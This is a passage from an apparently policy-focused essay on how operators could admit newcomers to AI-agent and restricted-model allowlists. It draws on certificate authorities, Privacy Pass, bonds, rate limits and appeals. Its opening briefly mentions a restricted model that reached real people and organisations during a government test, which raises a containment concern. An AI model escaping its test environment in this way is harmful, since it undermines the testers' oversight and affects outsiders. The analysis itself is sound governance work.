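A similar scheme for restricted AI models would need different expertise. A regulator can ask whether a university will keep a dataset on a secure server. Before giving a researcher access to an unrestricted Mythos 5, it would also have to judge whether she could contain a model that had reached real people and organisations during a government institute's test.

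## Lists designed to admit newcomers

An operator can keep an allowlist but change how newcomers get onto it. Each change below removes a different obstacle, and most also make some kind of abuse easier. Browser makers have long experience with several of these changes, because they keep allowlists of the organisations that vouch for websites.

### Rules that applicants can read and contest

Applicants know what to prepare when the criteria are public. Browser makers publish theirs for certificate authorities, the organisations whose certificates let a browser confirm that it has reached the right website. The Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion* points applicants to Google's minimum requirements for joining its list and staying on it. Attackers can study published criteria too, so publication is least risky for criteria that are hard to fake, such as an outside audit.

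Published rules can still favour incumbents. Google generally expects pending applicants to meet the latest version of its policy, including any criteria that apply only to applicants. But the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward Together* acknowledges that exemptions have let older authorities run some of their systems under outdated rules "effectively indefinitely". Google is looking for ways to end these exemptions.

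A deadline limits how long a newcomer must wait for an answer. Apple (2026) makes its final decisions on certificate authorities by the end of January for its spring software release and by the end of June for the autumn one. The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens if the operator misses it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that a government body test frontier models before release, but that a developer could go ahead if the testers didn't finish in time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that such a check is only as strong as the testers' capacity. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, an operator could exclude applicants by doing nothing. Giving applicants limited access when a decision is late would avoid both extremes.

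Giving reasons for refusals and allowing appeals helps an operator correct false exclusions. In the earlier example, a check refused about 5,000 legitimate applicants and 45 malicious ones. Suppose half the legitimate applicants appeal and succeed 80% of the time, while all the malicious ones appeal and succeed 10% of the time. The number of legitimate refusals per malicious one falls from 111 to about 74, but four or five more malicious applicants get in. A gang given detailed reasons would also learn what to fix before trying again.

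An appeal is of little use if a competitor decides it. In a letter to President Trump in May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that government reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. An AI developer could similarly require staff who sell its security products to step aside from deciding appeals.

### Duties that rise with risk

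A list's operator can require less of small actors than of those that could do more damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes reviewing only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It would count affiliated companies together so that a developer couldn't avoid review by splitting itself up.

This spares start-ups a fixed cost, but the operator no longer tracks small actors who can do serious harm cheaply. It can also move the barrier to a later stage of growth. Khan warns that audits and tests before release would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to enter the top tier, and that the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Adding duties in several steps would make each increase smaller.

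### Several operators and a shared credential

If several operators can admit newcomers, an applicant refused by one can try another. Suppose three operators each refuse 5% of honest applicants and admit 10% of malicious ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three would refuse only about one in 8,000 honest applicants. But a malicious applicant who tried all three would have a 27% chance of being admitted by at least one. Real operators look at similar evidence and make similar mistakes, so both effects would be smaller. Operators that charge applicants might also compete by being lenient.

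Newcomers save more time if every site accepts the same credential. Rescorla and Barnes want a small number of credentials to work at most sites, and they think the worst outcome would be for bots to keep facing demands for new ones. But a bot with a mistakenly approved or stolen credential can then use it at every site. If there is only one issuer, a mistaken refusal also shuts a newcomer out of every site, so a shared credential suits newcomers best when several operators can issue it.

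### Admission without a track record

With provisional admission, an operator admits a newcomer on low limits, monitors it closely and raises the limits if nothing goes wrong. This lets honest newcomers build a track record. But a patient gang can behave well during the trial, so the operator has to set the initial limits low enough that a newcomer can't do much harm, and keep monitoring it after the trial.

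A newcomer without a reputation can instead post a bond, a deposit it loses if it misbehaves. Suppose a gang expects to steal $50,000 and has a 60% chance of getting caught in time for the operator to keep the deposit. The deposit would have to exceed about $83,000 to make the theft unprofitable. An honest firm would get its money back, but borrowing that sum at 10% interest would cost it about $8,300 a year. A bond large enough to deter serious crime may therefore exclude the two engineers, and one they can afford would deter only petty abuse.

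If the engineers bought insurance, they would pay a premium rather than tie up the whole sum, and the insurer would have a financial reason to examine their safeguards. But insurers also prefer customers with a track record, and policies commonly exclude the customer's intentional crimes. Insurance is therefore better suited to compensating victims of an honest firm's accident than to stopping a gang.

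Subsidised verification keeps the check but has someone other than the applicant pay for it. This removes a cost that is hardest on small firms. It also lets attackers apply repeatedly at no charge, unless the operator limits free attempts per person or company.

Time-limited exclusivity applies mainly to restricted models. A developer could promise to widen access after six months, or once an open-weight model of similar ability appears, whichever comes first. Favoured companies' head start would then have a known limit. The developer could no longer delay wider access until defenders had finished their repairs, although it could allow itself one extension if it published its reasons.

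### How Privacy Pass works

With an anonymous credential, a visitor can prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. The best-known system, Privacy Pass, began in 2018 as a way to reduce the number of puzzles Cloudflare showed to suspected bots among users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how an AI platform could use such credentials to limit each user's agent.

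1. **Issue.** The engineers log in to the platform that runs their agent. The platform vouches for them to an issuer and allows them, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. **Blinding.** For each token, the agent picks a random number and disguises it. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original. The agent then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
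3. **Presentation.** The agent gives a shop the number and the signature. The shop checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the number there before.
4. **Rate limit.** Each token works once, so the agent can make at most 100 requests with an hour's supply.

One version of the disguise uses multiplication. In a toy example, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power of 3.

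Suppose the agent's number is 4. It picks 8 as a random disguise, calculates 4 × 8³ = 2,048 and sends the issuer the remainder, 2. The issuer calculates 2⁷ = 128 and returns the remainder, 29. The agent then looks for the number that leaves 29 when multiplied by 8, which is 16, since 16 × 8 = 128. It gives the shop 4 and 16, and the shop confirms that 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4.

The issuer saw 2 and 29, while the shop saw 4 and 16. They couldn't match these numbers by comparing records, because other tokens with other disguises would also have produced the 2. But only the issuer could have made the signature, so the shop knows the agent belongs to the approved group. Real tokens use numbers more than 600 digits long, which stops anyone from working out the secret power.

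A token holder's anonymity depends on how many others hold similar tokens. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) notes that a group of two hides its members much less well than a group of billions. The timing may also identify an agent that spends its token immediately after getting it.

### Newer credentials and their openness

A site can't cancel an ordinary Privacy Pass token after issuing it, so an attacker can keep using any tokens it has left. A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, stores a balance in a reusable credential. After each visit, the site returns an updated credential with a higher or lower balance, without learning the balance itself. The site can also refuse to return a credential, which ends the visitor's access.

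Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) builds a wider system around such counters. Any business with a suitable relationship to a user, such as a paid subscription, could vouch for them. A website, or a service acting for it, would choose which businesses to trust and issue its own credential, then adjust the user's access based on their behaviour. Someone with no business to vouch for them could still solve a puzzle or open an account. This combines competing operators with provisional admission, but newcomers would start with little access. Because the site can't see which business vouched for a visitor, it has to give everyone the starting access justified by the least reliable business it trusts.

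Anonymity alone doesn't make a list open. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, hide the user's identity but require a device that Apple controls. Mozilla argues that wide use of such tokens would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes Cloudflare's test for an acceptable system, which is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still get access.

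Mozilla's plan is at an early stage. In July 2026, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare submitted a related draft to the IETF, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). No working group had adopted it at that point.

### When nobody can trace a harmful user

If the gang uses anonymous tokens to test stolen passwords at a shop, the shop can reject the requests it recognises as harmful, but it can't use the tokens to identify the sender. It has no name to give the police, and the company that vouched for the gang can't tell which customer to remove. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some patterns of misuse, including password attacks, become harder to detect. Shops can still use other clues, such as network addresses.

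Members of a group can also pool their tokens, which Davidson and colleagues call a hoarding attack. If 50 people each gave one bot 100 tokens an hour, it could make 5,000 requests an hour. Limits on issuing tokens reduce the problem but don't identify who is pooling them.

Rescorla and Barnes's proposal also disadvantages honest newcomers, because a site can't use the credential to build a reputation for a particular bot. The engineers could get into more shops on their first day, but a year of good behaviour would not improve their agent's reputation. They would need a signed identity for that, such as the one Web Bot Auth provides.

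### Web certificates and Let's Encrypt

A website that offers a secure connection sends the browser a certificate, which ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. The browser normally accepts the certificate only if it traces back to a certificate authority on the browser maker's list, known as a root programme. Browser makers vet the certificate authorities, which in turn check websites.

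Gaining initial admission is still hard. According to the CA/Browser Forum (2026), about 30 certificate authorities were going through Mozilla's admission process in March 2026. Russia set up its own authority in 2022, after Western ones left the country, but the major browsers never accepted it.

Let's Encrypt gives websites certificates for free. Software on a website's server requests a certificate, shows that it controls the domain, for example by placing a code on the site, and later renews the certificate automatically. Let's Encrypt issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015 and was often issuing ten million a day by late 2025, according to the nonprofit that runs it (Internet Security Research Group, 2025). The share of Firefox connections using encryption rose from under 30% to about 80% in roughly five years. Browsers also contributed to this rise when they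 began warning people about unencrypted pages.

Small sites benefited early. *No domain left behind* (2016) found that Let's Encrypt's users came mostly from the cheaper part of the web-hosting market. But *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found early signs of its certificates on sites carrying malware and on domains that imitated popular sites by misspelling their names. Anyone who controls a domain can pass the check, including criminals. This is tolerable because the certificate proves only that the visitor has reached that domain. A free check of whether someone should have access to a powerful hacking model would have to establish much more.

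### Cheap certificates and concentrated issuers

Let's Encrypt opened the market to websites, but a few authorities still issue most certificates. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024) examined the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries in May 2023. Of the 45 authorities in use, seven served 98% of the sites. The average national concentration index was about 2,000, which is high enough for American competition agencies to call a market highly concentrated.

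Let's Encrypt's apparent size depends on what one counts. The 2025 figures below come from Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis*, and the 2026 figures come from W3Techs' *Usage of SSL certificate authorities broken down by DNS server providers*.

| Measure | Let's Encrypt | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of certificates issued | 46.1% | June 2025 |
| Rank by actual use in Firefox | Third | June 2025 |
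| Share of websites with a known authority | 67.5% | September 2026 |
| Share of such websites using Cloudflare's DNS service | 29.1% | September 2026 |

The three largest certificate authorities alone give an index of about 5,055 on W3Techs' figures for all websites. W3Techs attributes 21.8% of all websites to GlobalSign, and 70.5% of those using Cloudflare's DNS service, but Google probably issued many of these sites' certificates. Cloudflare's issuers in 2023 included Google but not GlobalSign, and W3Techs counts certificates by the organisation named in the root certificate, according to *IdenTrust is № 1*, a discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum. Moving most of GlobalSign's share to Google would barely change the index.

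Cheap admission applied only to websites, so it didn't prevent this concentration among the authorities that check them. A new authority still has to satisfy the browser makers, and it can't undercut certificates that are already free. Even Let's Encrypt needed an established authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates, and its operator, the Internet Security Research Group, acknowledges that the service couldn't have launched without this help. Automation also favours large authorities, since the same software can serve one site or a million.

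Many site owners never choose an authority. Akiwate and colleagues think hosting companies' choices probably explain much of the concentration. When a website builder such as Squarespace or Shopify adopts Let's Encrypt, many sites start using it at once. A subsidised checker of AI agents could grow in the same way if Cloudflare or a similar company made it the default.

This kind of concentration may be harmless for the two engineers, because they can get a free certificate in minutes. Akiwate and colleagues add that fewer authorities means fewer targets for attackers, although most countries then depend on American organisations. A dominant list operator that sold security products or judged applicants case by case would be more worrying than one that gives the same certificate to anyone who passes a simple automated test.

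### Limits on conduct that apply to everyone

An operator can also admit any AI actor and subject newcomers and incumbents to the same rate limits, monitoring and blocks on specific actions, such as attacking a live website.

Pattison and colleagues describe a court case from 2000 in which eBay stopped an auction-comparison company from crawling its site. The crawler accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, and a rate limit could have reduced that load without excluding the company.

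A site that limits the number of attempts per identity has to make identities scarce, but it doesn't have to know anyone's name. Suppose a gang wants to try a million stolen passwords in a day, and each identity may make 100 attempts an hour. The gang would need 417 identities. At 26 cents each, the price of a fake American account in the Cambridge study, they would cost about $108. If each identity required a $100 payment, one of Rescorla and Barnes's examples of an admission policy, they would cost $41,700.

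These controls can replace vetting when a single action does little harm, the operator can recognise abuse as it happens, and there is time to stop or undo it. Reading public pages usually meets all three conditions. Buying with a stolen card meets them only if the shop can hold the order for checking. Writing an exploit doesn't meet them, because a defender and a thief may ask for the same code, and the thief can keep it after losing the account.

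### The engineers at three gates

The engineers' agent needs only a few of a shop's public web pages. The owner could let any agent read up to 20 pages an hour and require vetting only for customer accounts. The owner could enforce the limit with an anonymous token, and the engineers could add a signature if they wanted the shop to recognize them on later visits. The gang could also read 20 pages an hour, but it can already do that with an ordinary browser. A small shop would need Cloudflare or a competitor to offer this as a simple setting.

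The engineers' $50,000 of computing falls far below the proposed thresholds for thorough checks. A compute provider could take payment in advance, confirm their company's registration and start them on a modest number of chips. If they grew, a single set of verified documents accepted by every provider would save them from repeating the checks and save small providers much of the cost of checking, but a forged set would also be accepted everywhere. Anonymous tokens are poorly suited to this system because providers need to know when several accounts belong to one customer so they can add up its computing.

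An appeal may not help a newcomer if a provider drops it because one founder has ties to China and the account earns too little to justify the risk. The government could reduce that risk by protecting providers from penalties when they have honestly completed a standard check. This would make providers more willing to accept unusual customers, but it would give them less reason to look beyond the check.

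Limits on conduct aren't enough for the restricted model, so the engineers would still have to prove who they are. The developer could admit them provisionally and let the model test only shops that had agreed. Each shop could confirm its consent by placing a code on its website, much as sites do for Let's Encrypt. The engineers could then show good work without needing two years of references. But a flaw in one shop's checkout software may exist in thousands of others, and a gang could use the model to find it on a shop of its own, then exploit it elsewhere. During the trial, the developer would have to withhold working exploits and give the engineers only a description of the flaw and a suggested repair.

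Getting permission to sell a service built on the model is a separate obstacle for the engineers. The developer would find it harder to refuse them just because they compete with its own scanner if it published its criteria, decided within a month and allowed appeals to someone outside the organization. If it had also promised to end exclusive access after six months, the engineers would at least know how long their savings had to last.
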